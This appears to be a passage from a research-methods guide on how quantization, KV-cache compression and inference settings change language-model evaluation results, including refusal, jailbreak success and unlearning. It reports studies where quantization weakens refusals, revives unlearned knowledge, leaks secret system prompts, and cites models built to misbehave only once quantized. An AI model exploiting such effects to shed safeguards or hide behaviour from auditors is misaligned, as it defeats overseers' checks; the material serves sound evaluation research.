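If every input to this row is 1, the output is −0.57 with the original weights, −0.60 at 4 bits and about −0.569 at 8 bits.

A single large weight can make the other weights in its row much less accurate. If the first weight were −8, the 4-bit step would be 1 and the other three weights would become zero. Software therefore gives each small group of weights its own scale. The scales take up space, so a "4-bit" copy with groups of 64 may use 4.5 bits per weight.

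Better methods use sample text to reduce the effect of rounding errors. GPTQ adjusts weights to compensate for the errors, and AWQ chooses scales that protect the most influential weights. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on laptops, has its own quantization formats, such as Q4_K_M. Two 4-bit copies of the same model made with different methods can therefore contain quite different errors.

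### What to round, and when

A label such as W4A16 means that the weights are stored in 4 bits and the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes for each token, in 16. Activations are harder to round than weights because a few of them can be 100 times larger than average. An engine can also round the key-value cache, which stores vectors for all earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the text, so rounding it saves more memory in long conversations.

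Most quantized copies are made by converting a finished model, but some developers train the model to work at low precision. OpenAI did the later stages of gpt-oss's training with most of the weights in a 4-bit format, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). *DeepSeek-V4* describes the usual technique, which computes with rounded weights during training but applies each update to a high-precision copy. Kimi's announcement of K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, explains that ordinary quantization often hurts reasoning models because their outputs are so long. Moonshot therefore trained this model for 4-bit weights and ran all its published benchmarks that way, so the 4-bit version is the original model and not a converted copy.

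Training a model for low precision can restore its accuracy without restoring its exact behavior. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) found that a quantized model matched the original's behavior more closely when it was trained to imitate the original than when the usual training was repeated.

### The same accuracy with different answers

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After quantization, 50 right answers become wrong and 50 wrong answers become right. Accuracy is still 70 percent, even though 100 answers have changed between right and wrong.

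Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, measured the effect of compression by counting flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They compared six quantization schemes with the 16-bit originals on seven tests. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 percent, while as many as 13.6 percent of answers flipped. Only one scheme, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, caused almost no flips. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the count by 20 to 40 percent.

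The random damage from quantization corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B had an average gap of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0 percent of its right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones. At those rates, a model with 600 right answers out of 1,000 would lose 30 of them and change about 53 of its wrong ones. If half of those 53 became correct, accuracy would fall by only about 0.4 points.

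Perplexity can hide changes in the same way, because it averages over tokens that became more likely and tokens that became less likely.

A flip count needs a baseline, because even tiny changes flip answers that were nearly tied. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used an 8-bit copy as the baseline. Three small models received 562 harmful requests, each followed by the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. A grader labelled each reply as harmful or not.

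| Model | Labels changed at 8 bits | Net change in harmful replies at 8 bits | Labels changed at 4 bits | Net change at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.6% | +0.7 points | 18.0% | +6.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.1% | −1.2 points | 18.5% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.0% | −1.2 points | 8.0% | −1.6 points |

Rerunning 100 of the requests on the original weights of the first two models gave identical text, so rounding caused the changes. Only Qwen2.5's change at 4 bits was statistically significant. Nearly a fifth of Llama's labels changed at 4 bits, but the rate stayed the same.

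Researchers who have access to the models' answer probabilities can estimate the flip rate without generating full replies. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites a study of 19 language models in which the flip rate was close to the average total variation between the original's and the copy's answer probabilities. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, so a change from 55/45 to 50/50 counts as 5 percent. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cautions that its mathematical explanation assumes very small, evenly spread noise, which real compression does not produce.

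### Refusal, bias and truthfulness

Kaya also gave the models 400 jailbreak prompts with no prefill. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0 percent of them at full precision and 34.8 percent at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was not better at recognizing harm. Quantization made Qwen2.5 more compliant in one test and Llama less compliant in another.

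Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the same size would do this by shuffling the rounding errors or replacing them with random noise, and the resulting shifts averaged close to zero. Applying half of Llama's actual rounding error barely changed the probabilities it gave to ordinary text but lowered compliance by 5.8 points. Q4_K_M did not significantly shift either model. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of errors, and neither the number of bits nor a perplexity check predicts it.

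The size of Qwen2.5's shift is less certain than its direction. The shift was 19.4 points by Kaya's own labels, with an interval from 6 to 33, and 6.2 points by the grader's. The 128-token limit cut off 85 percent of the 4-bit replies, and the grader often missed replies that had only begun to comply.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger losses in an audit of six models with up to 7 billion weights. Seven of 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies refused 12 to 68 points less often than the original models, although a measure of text quality fell by less than 2 points or rose. Q4_K_M changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points, according to a grader's labels. When a second grader, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 items, the same copies counted as dangerous.

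There are two reasons to be cautious about the largest losses. First, the two copies of Llama 3.2 1B that lost over 60 points of refusal also gained more than 8 points in quality score. Rounding alone seems unlikely to improve a model that much, so the setups may have differed in some other way, such as the chat template. Second, Kaya also tested a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B and found 5.2 points less compliance with jailbreaks, whereas Kadadekar found 21 points less refusal of harmful requests. The prompts and copies differed, so a result for "GPTQ" as a method would mean little.

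Using an 8-bit copy can also change an attack's success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran an attack on Llama 3.1 8B with different templates. With the same template, rounding the model to 8 bits lowered the success rate from 77 to 71 percent. They report a drop of 14 points, but they compare the 8-bit copy with a 16-bit run that used another template.

Evidence on bias and truthfulness is thinner. Kadadekar measured both and found that the relationship between quality and safety scores changed direction from model to model. The two graders agreed on 98 percent of the bias labels but only 74 percent of the truthfulness labels, so small changes in truthfulness would be hard to trust. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) found in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.5 to 52.8 for the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B and did not change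 for the 405B model.

Rounding only the cache can weaken refusal too. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested 11 models and counted how many of each model's refusals turned into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. Gemma 2 9B lost few refusals at 3 bits but 91.8 percent at 2 bits. With the vLLM engine's 8-bit floating-point caches, Qwen2.5 7B lost 30.3 or 7.1 percent of its refusals, depending on the format, compared with 0.2 percent with a simulated 8-bit integer cache.

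This measure doesn't count responses that changed from compliance to refusal. In one comparison, 15.8 percent of Mixtral's refusals became compliance, but its overall refusal rate rose slightly, from 37.5 to 38.4 percent. Lost refusals are a problem for an operator who promised to block particular requests, but they don't show that the model complies more often overall.

### Unlearned knowledge that returns

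Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or dangerous information. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that 4-bit rounding can bring the knowledge back. The table gives scores on questions about news articles that one unlearning method was meant to remove.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
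|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the articles | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 |
| The same model after unlearning | 28.9 | 26.9 | 50.1 |
| Never trained on the articles | 33.1 | Not reported | 36.0 |

A model that seems to have unlearned material at full precision recalls it almost as well as the original model once it is quantized to 4 bits. Among unlearning methods that tried to preserve the model's other abilities, the average share of the targeted knowledge that remained rose from 21 percent at full precision to 83 percent at 4 bits. Quantizing with GPTQ or AWQ did not prevent this. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a rise from about 13 to 54 percent on the same news data.

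Zhang and colleagues think this happens because these methods change the weights very little, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. In the earlier row, suppose unlearning moves 0.31 to 0.318. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to 0.3125 and 0.31875. If weights are spread evenly between the rounding levels, a change of 0.008 alters only 8 percent of the 4-bit values. *QUAIL* (2026) makes the same argument. The few weights that cross a rounding boundary change by a full step, so some of the update survives in scattered weights.

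Larger updates are less likely to be lost in rounding, but they can damage the model more. Zhang and colleagues tried a high learning rate on the parts of the network most relevant to the unwanted knowledge. With one method, this kept the knowledge from returning at 4 bits, but the model's TruthfulQA score fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

Other light fine-tuning could disappear in the same way. If a researcher uses small weight changes to give a model a hidden behavior and then quantizes the model, an auditing method may fail to find the behavior because quantization removed it. Quantization can also bring out a behavior that was absent at full precision. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues on models built to behave well at full precision and badly once quantized.

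### Instructions dropped from the cache

Some engines save memory by deleting cache entries instead of rounding them. The tokens for those entries stay in the saved prompt, but the model can no longer attend to them. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five such methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each system prompt contained an order not to reveal the instructions, followed by an ordinary instruction about how to answer.

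As compression increased, the models mostly kept following the ordinary instruction but began to reveal it when asked, despite an order to keep it secret. Several compression methods had deleted more of the entries for the secrecy order than for the ordinary instruction. When the secrecy order came last, the models instead became worse at following the ordinary instruction. At very high compression, leaks became rarer again because too little of the prompt remained to repeat.

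When a model breaks a rule placed in a long system prompt, the compressed cache may therefore be the cause. Running the same items with the full cache would show whether it is.

### Large studies that find little loss

Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models, using carefully tuned quantization. The table gives the average score on seven academic tests.

| Model | 16-bit original | 8-bit floating point | 8-bit integers | 4-bit weights |
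|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 74.1 | 73.6 | 74.3 | 73.1 |
| 70B | 84.4 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| 405B | 86.8 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 86.8 |

The larger quantized models also stayed close to the original's wording. More recently, *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, reported that NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, lowered scores by an average of 0.6 points for a 375-billion-weight model and 1.1 points for a 32-billion-weight one. The loss can vary by task. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that an NVFP4 copy of Llama 3.1 8B lost 3.8 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MMLU.

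These results are compatible with the safety findings, because average accuracy doesn't measure flips or changes in refusal. The studies also tested different models. The strongest evidence of lost refusals after weight quantization comes from models with at most 7 billion weights, while the most reassuring accuracy results come from much larger ones. It is still unclear how often weight quantization changes refusal in the largest open models.

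### When a quantized copy is good enough

An 8-bit copy is the safer choice where memory allows, since none of Kaya's 8-bit copies shifted a rate significantly after correction for multiple tests. A 4-bit copy is fine for debugging a harness or choosing prompts. It can also support a claim that an ability is possible, at least for that copy, but if it fails, rounding may be the reason. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation, used 4-bit copies of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 to fit them into memory. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights would take about 1,340 gigabytes at 16 bits and 340 at 4.

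Quantization can bias a comparison even when every condition uses the same quantized copy. Llama's 4-bit copy complied with jailbreaks 10 points less often than the original model, but its compliance with prefilled replies did not change. A researcher who compared the two attacks on that copy would therefore underestimate how effective jailbreaks are relative to prefill.

The findings that most need a recheck at full precision are:

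- refusal rates, jailbreak success and rare harmful behavior
- the effects of unlearning or light fine-tuning
- failures on long reasoning tasks
- any result that the paper attributes to the original model

The recheck can be small because both versions receive the same items. If 10 percent of labels flip, the standard error of the net change is √(0.10 / n). With 400 items, the 95 percent interval is plus or minus about 3 points, so a few hours on a rented machine may be enough. Unlearning experiments should also test a 4-bit copy of any model that seems to have forgotten at full precision.

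### Has the provider quantized the model?

The provider's listing is the first place to check a model's number format, but a format with more bits does not always mean a more faithful copy. Featherless' *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) lists an 8-bit format for a model that Moonshot released at 4 bits. Other companies publish converted copies for providers to use, as NVIDIA (2026) did with a 4-bit version of Kimi K3. A researcher can ask the provider which file it runs and whether it also compresses the cache.

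If the provider returns log probabilities for text the user supplies, a researcher can compare them with those from a trusted copy. Kaya's 8-bit copies changed the average log probability per token by at most 0.002, while the standard 4-bit copies changed it by 0.038 to 0.144. This test would probably detect 4-bit weights but could easily miss 8-bit ones.

When log probabilities are unavailable, the researcher can count flips instead. The baseline is the number of flips between two runs of the trusted copy on different engines or at different loads. A wrong template or a lost setting can also raise the provider's flips above that baseline, so the researcher should first do the provider audits described earlier.

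## Testing whether a reported difference survives other settings

Most published findings are differences between two models or two treatments. A paper reports, for example, that a new training method raised accuracy or that fine-tuning made a model refuse less. The settings in the earlier sections can shift both scores in such a comparison, and by different amounts. A researcher can check whether the difference depends on them in four steps:

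1. Tune both sides equally. Choose the template, temperature and token limit for each model on separate items, and give each model the same number of attempts. In the min-p dispute, the method with more attempts had an advantage from luck alone.
2. Compare the two sides item by item.
3. Change one setting at a time for both sides, then change several together.
4. Report the smallest and largest difference across all reasonable configurations, and list any configuration left out, with the reason.

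### Comparing the same items

Suppose a base model and a trained version of it each answer the same 500 questions once.

| | Base model right | Base model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model right | 300 | 55 |
| Trained model wrong | 35 | 110 |

The trained model scores 71 percent and the base model 67 percent. On 410 questions, both models were right or both were wrong, so those questions don't favor either model. On the other 90, called discordant items, the trained model alone was right 55 times and the base model alone 35 times. If the models were equally good, each discordant item would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 4.5 percent of the time. This calculation is known as McNemar's test.

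With b items that only the trained model got right, c that only the base model got right, and n items in total, the difference is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here the standard error is 1.9 points, so the 95 percent interval for the 4-point difference runs from 0.3 to 7.7. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 2.9 points and an interval from −1.7 to 9.7. With several samples per question, the researcher can average each model's score on each question and calculate the standard error from the spread of the differences between the two models' averages.

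Reading the discordant replies helps explain the difference. Suppose 40 of the base model's 55 losses contain the right answer in a form the parser missed. Correcting those scores would raise the base model to 75 percent and put it ahead. The 35 items that only the base model got right need to be read the same way, because correcting only the base model's scores would create a new bias.

### Changing settings separately and together

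Suppose the original test used a strict parser and a short token limit, and the researcher tries a better parser and a longer limit.

| Configuration | Base model | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 70% | 21 points |
| Better parser only | 57% | 72% | 15 points |
| Longer limit only | 51% | 72% | 21 points |
| Both changes | 64% | 75% | 11 points |

Changing one setting at a time suggests that the parser accounts for 6 points of the gain and the limit for none, but changing both together removes 10 points. Some of the base model's replies were too long for the limit and also ended in a form the strict parser couldn't read, so fixing only one problem didn't recover them.

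The range of 11 to 21 points is not a confidence interval, and the four configurations shouldn't be weighted equally. If hand-checking shows that the strict parser misses correct answers, results that depend on it are wrong, and the best estimate is 11 points. The researcher should decide which configurations are reasonable before seeing the differences. Six settings with two options each give 64 combinations, so the researcher may have to test a random sample, which can miss the extremes.

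A comparison of two models should report the range of the difference between their scores, because the separate ranges of the scores can mislead. If model A scores 60 percent with one prompt and 70 with another, while B scores 57 and 67, their ranges overlap although A leads by 3 points each time. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, found that Llama 3.1 405B beat the 70B version on MMLU-Pro by 70.5 to 69.5 percent with one order of the answer options and by 75 to 63 with another, so changing the order moved its lead from 1 point to 12.

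### Seven papers with low baselines

Reinforcement learning on Qwen models has become the main test case for such checks. In this training, a program usually grades each answer and rewards the correct ones. Several 2025 papers reported that Qwen models improved greatly at mathematics with a single training example, with no outside reward, or even with random rewards.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven of these papers in a 2025 essay. They compared each paper's score for the starting model with Qwen's own figures or those in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model did in a standard evaluation. The essay suggests that the papers used unsuitable answer formats, parsers, temperatures or output limits,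 or left out worked examples that would have taught the model the format. These causes are partly guesses based on the settings the papers describe.

One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, used a baseline score of about 49 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3 percent. The last column of the table shows how much of each gain would remain if the trained models kept their scores and only the baseline changed.

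| Reward during training | Reported gain | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Agreement with the majority of samples | 26.5 | 11.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 9.3 |
| Correct answers, one training example | 24.4 | 9.1 |
| Random | 21.4 | 6.1 |
| Answer in the right format | 16.4 | 1.1 |

A reader of the essay objected to this assumption because nobody had run the trained models under the better settings. Those settings might have added 15 points to every model, in which case the reported gains would stand. The authors agreed that re-evaluating all the models would be ideal, but as far as they knew, the papers had not released the trained weights. Their main point, they said, was to ask whether the training improves reasoning if a change of inference settings can raise accuracy. The question is fair, but it supports only the conclusion that the papers gave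 too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false.

### Testing released models on one setup

When the weights are public, a researcher can run both models in a comparison. Hochlehnert and colleagues did this with one software setup and one type of GPU, tuned the temperature and top-p for each model, and averaged ten runs on AIME and three on MATH500. The table gives some of their results in percent. R1-Distill is a small model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

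| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, starting model | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 percent, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Of the models trained from R1-Distill 1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests. Reinforcement learning did improve the Qwen base model by 12 to 15 points on MATH500, even measured from the higher baseline. On the newer AIME'25, the same models gained at most 2 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, though a small gain could easily go undetected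 on a test of 30 questions.

The paper also includes an example of too much skepticism. One of its charts shows that the new methods' averages fall within the spread of single runs of R1-Distill, but an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run, so this overlap doesn't rule out a real improvement. STILL-3's 6-point lead on AIME'24 is about 2.6 standard errors for those 30 questions, so it may well be real on that set, although it shrinks to 1.7 points on AIME'25.

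Changing a single setting can easily produce a gain of that size. On small benchmarks, scores varied by as much as 15 points with the seed, 15 with the temperature, 8 with top-p and 8 with the computing cluster. The paper reports that the evaluation software changes scores by 1 to 2 points, but one model in its comparison scored 22.2 percent with one program and 17.7 percent with another.

These differences make it risky to compare scores from different papers. STILL-3's developers reported 39.3 percent on AIME'24. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a score 7.9 points lower in their own standardized run, which implies about 31.5 percent. Against the same 28.7 percent baseline, the gain would be 10.6, 6.0 or 2.8 points, depending on whose score one uses. Tu and colleagues caution that some of their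 gaps also reflect different ways of averaging samples. They still consider reinforcement learning effective, but would treat claimed gains in reasoning as provisional until both sides of the comparison have had the same number of attempts.

### Rescoring both sides

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) ran a version of the test needed to address the objection. Lyu generated replies from released base models and the models trained from them, then scored the same replies with parsers from public code and with a new parser that accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text.

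For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public parsers and 4.0 with the new parser. About 82 percent of the reported gain therefore came from the answer format, with a 95 percent interval from 77 to 87. The base models usually stated their answers in the text, while the trained models more often put them in the box that the parsers checked first.

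Lyu then changed one choice in the analysis at a time, such as the prompt, the parser's strictness, or which models and tests were averaged. The share due to format stayed between 75 and 87 percent, and it was 77 percent when language models, rather than the parser, read the replies. This is strong evidence that better scoring would have helped one side more than the other on these tests.

Lyu's result does not settle the dispute about mathematics scores. On MATH500 and GSM8K, both the base and trained models boxed almost all their readable answers, so parsers that looked only in the box created almost no false gain. Format also explained little of the gain in a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with another recipe. Lyu's prompts and some combinations of parser and test were also new, so the 82 percent figure can't be used to correct published scores.

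Researchers can also separate formatting gains from other gains by training a control model that is rewarded only for using the right format. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that such a reward improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by about 29 points on MATH500. Rewarding correct answers to a single problem added another 7.4 points, even though both models boxed their answers about equally often. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) likewise found that short training mostly taught formatting. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy under lenient scoring from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, so longer training improved more than formatting.

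### Do random rewards work?

In *Mirage or Method?* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues tested whether the surprising results extend beyond Qwen and mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with different rewards. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test and model | Start | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
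| MATH500, Llama | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks), Qwen | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 |
| KOR-Bench operations (invented rules), Qwen | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 |
| KOR-Bench operations, Llama | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 |

Correct rewards helped in every case, while random rewards helped mainly on tasks the model could already solve given several attempts. Exceptions included a gain of 8.7 points on logic puzzles that Qwen could hardly solve at the start. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's existing ability determines whether poor rewards work.

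Their own baseline needs the same check as the others. They reported 40.8 percent for the Qwen model on MATH500, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6 percent for the same model. Against the higher baseline, correct rewards would have raised the score by 6.4 points instead of 30.2, and random rewards would have lowered it by 7.1 points. As before, this assumes that better settings would not have raised the trained models' scores. The contrast between Qwen and Llama may be more reliable than the size of any gain.

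Other researchers explain the Qwen results differently. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of the apparent gain to the template, because training mostly brought the model up to the score it already reached without one. This matches the bare-question results described earlier. The paper also suggests that the model had seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, by a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, points instead to a step in the training algorithm that strengthens habits the model already has. One such habit, reasoning by writing code, rose from about 65 to over 90 percent of replies. *Checking the Checkers* describes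 the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings.

### Safety scores after fine-tuning

Similar problems affect claims that harmless fine-tuning makes a model less safe. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested 150 checkpoints of a small Llama model and Mistral 7B. They repeated each training run with five seeds and gave the models 440 unsafe requests.

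In every case, fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data raised the share of requests that the models fulfilled, but the size of the effect varied. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average share for the Llama models but made no clear difference for Mistral. The training seed also mattered. In the most extreme case, the same model trained on the same data fulfilled 73 or 82 percent of requests, depending only on the seed. A researcher who trains one model with a new safety method and one without it could therefore see a 9-point benefit from a method that does nothing. Item-by-item comparison can't remove this error because the seed changes the model itself, so the researcher has to train several models with the method and several without it.

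The same group later found a case in which the apparent harm was a scoring error. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned models on tests that require a single letter or word as the answer. Harm scores for the Qwen models then fluctuated widely. Some of the models had begun to answer unsafe requests with a single letter too, and Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, so the scores recorded a lost ability to answer as a loss of safety. Most of the apparent changes in refusal in the batching study described earlier also came from the scorer.

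The general finding that fine-tuning can weaken refusals still holds after these corrections, but the size of the effect is harder to determine. In the 2026 study, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe after training as before it, and measures of harm and compliance supported different conclusions about the same checkpoints.

Beyer and colleagues call for standard settings in jailbreak research. They found that mishandling a single whitespace token could lower an attack's success by 28 percent. The graders were also biased, and two common ones differed by up to 24 percent on some models and 25 percent on some attacks. They recommend documenting templates, tokenization and quantization, giving attacks equal budgets, using more than one grader, and checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defense.

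They also present the case against stricter standards. Large tests are expensive, and 50 prompts can be enough to detect a large effect. Machine learning has also made progress with flawed measurements.

A standard setting can favor one side. Many attacks try to make the model begin with "Sure, here", so a model that usually agrees in other words looks harder to break than it is. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning settings for each model, which avoids this problem but makes it easier for researchers to favor their own method. Researchers can address both risks by reporting results under one shared configuration and one tuned equally for each side. An ordinary refusal rate has no best score to tune toward, so the second configuration should be the one users get.

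### When settings make little difference

Many comparisons are less fragile than these. Epoch AI compared published GPQA-Diamond scores for models from eight developers with its own results. Seven of the published scores came from the developers. Mistral had not reported one, so Epoch AI used a third-party evaluator's score that Mistral endorsed. The differences ranged from −2.7 to +2.8 points, and none was significant.

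| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 |

The published scores were 0.7 points higher on average than Epoch AI's, so any systematic exaggeration on this test was probably small. For any single model, a gap smaller than about 4 to 6 points would have been undetectable. Because both sides used the same questions, comparing results question by question would have been more sensitive, but that required the developers' individual answers. Epoch AI also tested only one model per developer, on one benchmark.

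Changing the prompt or temperature made no significant difference to gpt-oss-120b's results on the same questions, although the test was small. A strong reasoning model usually follows the requested format and has enough tokens to finish its answer, which removes two of the main causes of the Qwen dispute.

Settings matter more for agents. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions, moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. A researcher with a limited budget can therefore test a strong model on multiple-choice questions with a few prompts and a working endpoint, and save the full set of configurations for agents, base models and newly fine-tuned models.

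## Recording and fixing the inference configuration

Testing a result under other settings requires knowing which settings produced it. A researcher may choose five or six of these settings by hand, while the rest come from defaults in several layers of software.

### Where an unset value comes from

Developers of open models usually publish recommended sampling settings in a file called `generation_config.json`, next to the weights. Modular, which makes an inference engine, documents a common order of precedence: the user's value comes first, then the value in the model's file, then the engine's built-in default.

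*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives a top-k of 20 as the default for Qwen3.8-27B on vLLM. If a researcher runs this model through Inspect without setting top-k, Inspect omits the field, the client library doesn't add it, and the vLLM server fills in 20. Running the same weights another way, such as with Hugging Face's Transformers library, can result in a different top-k.

| Route | File sets top-k to 20 | File has no top-k |
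|---|---|---|
| vLLM server, setting omitted | 20 | No limit |
| vLLM server started with `--generation-config vllm` | No limit | No limit |
| Python script that passes vLLM its own sampling object | No limit | No limit |
| Transformers, with sampling turned on | 20 | 50 |

Default sampling settings can also depend on the engine version. vLLM's *Offline Inference With Default Generation Config* describes an early release that ignored the model's generation config file unless the user set an option to "auto". In later releases, the server read the file by default, so an upgrade can change the top-k of an unchanged request. The file for the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL set top-k to 1, so a temperature sweep on a default server would have used greedy decoding at every temperature.

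Default output limits vary even more. The default has long been 16 tokens in vLLM's sampling object and 20 in Transformers, while a vLLM chat server lets a reply fill the rest of the context window. Llama Stack's *remote::vllm*, which documents a connector between applications and a vLLM server, lists a default of 4,096 tokens.

Setting one sampling value can change others. According to *Sampling Parameters*, the provider Sutro uses a temperature of 0.75 and an output limit of 1,024 tokens if the user sends no sampling settings. If such a request asks for JSON, Sutro also adds a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. If the user sends any sampling setting, Sutro uses vLLM's defaults for all the settings the user didn't send. Sending a temperature of 0.75 therefore changes the output limit and removes the penalty from JSON requests.

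Inspect also reads settings from environment variables and from a `.env` file. UK AISI's *Options* explains that if the working folder has no such file, Inspect searches the folders above it. Two colleagues can therefore type the same command and run different experiments. UK AISI's *Using Models* shows how to run one model at low and high reasoning effort in a single command, and warns that adding `--reasoning-effort medium` overrides both settings. Both runs would then use medium effort, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that effort makes no difference.

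### Requested, sent and applied

A value can also change after the researcher has set it.

| Setup | Intended | Sent | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude through current Inspect | Temperature 0 | Nothing | The API's default |
| Claude Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0 | The default |
| Open model on vLLM | Temperature 0.001 | Temperature 0.001 | 0.01 or greedy decoding |
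| Qwen3.8-27B in the Pi coding agent | Temperature 0.6 | Nothing | Temperature 1.0 |

UK AISI's *Model Providers* explains that Anthropic's API rejects temperature, top-p and top-k from version 2026-10-21 on, so Inspect leaves them out and logs a warning. The log's settings field records the configuration the user specified, so it can list a temperature that Inspect never sent. Mintlify's copy of the vLLM documentation mentions both a minimum temperature of 0.01 and a switch to greedy decoding below that value.

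Feng and colleagues could document the last case because a proxy recorded every request. They gave coding agents 212 tasks with an opportunity to do harm, such as leaking a password, and paired each task with a harmless version. They ran 11 models in five scaffolds, though not in every combination. Each model had a baseline configuration, but only one scaffold, Mini-SWE-agent, used it directly.

| Scaffold | Temperature | Reasoning effort | Output limit per call |
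|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-agent | As in the baseline | As in the baseline | 128,000 for Claude |
| Claude Code | Not sent | High | 64,000 for Claude, 32,000 for others |
| Codex | Not sent | Medium for GPT-5.5, low for GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported |
| OpenCode | Not sent | Medium for GPT models | 8,192 |
| Pi | Not sent | Not sent | 8,192 |

For the Qwen models that the team hosted itself, the proxy also translated Claude Code's "high" into the engine's "extra-high".

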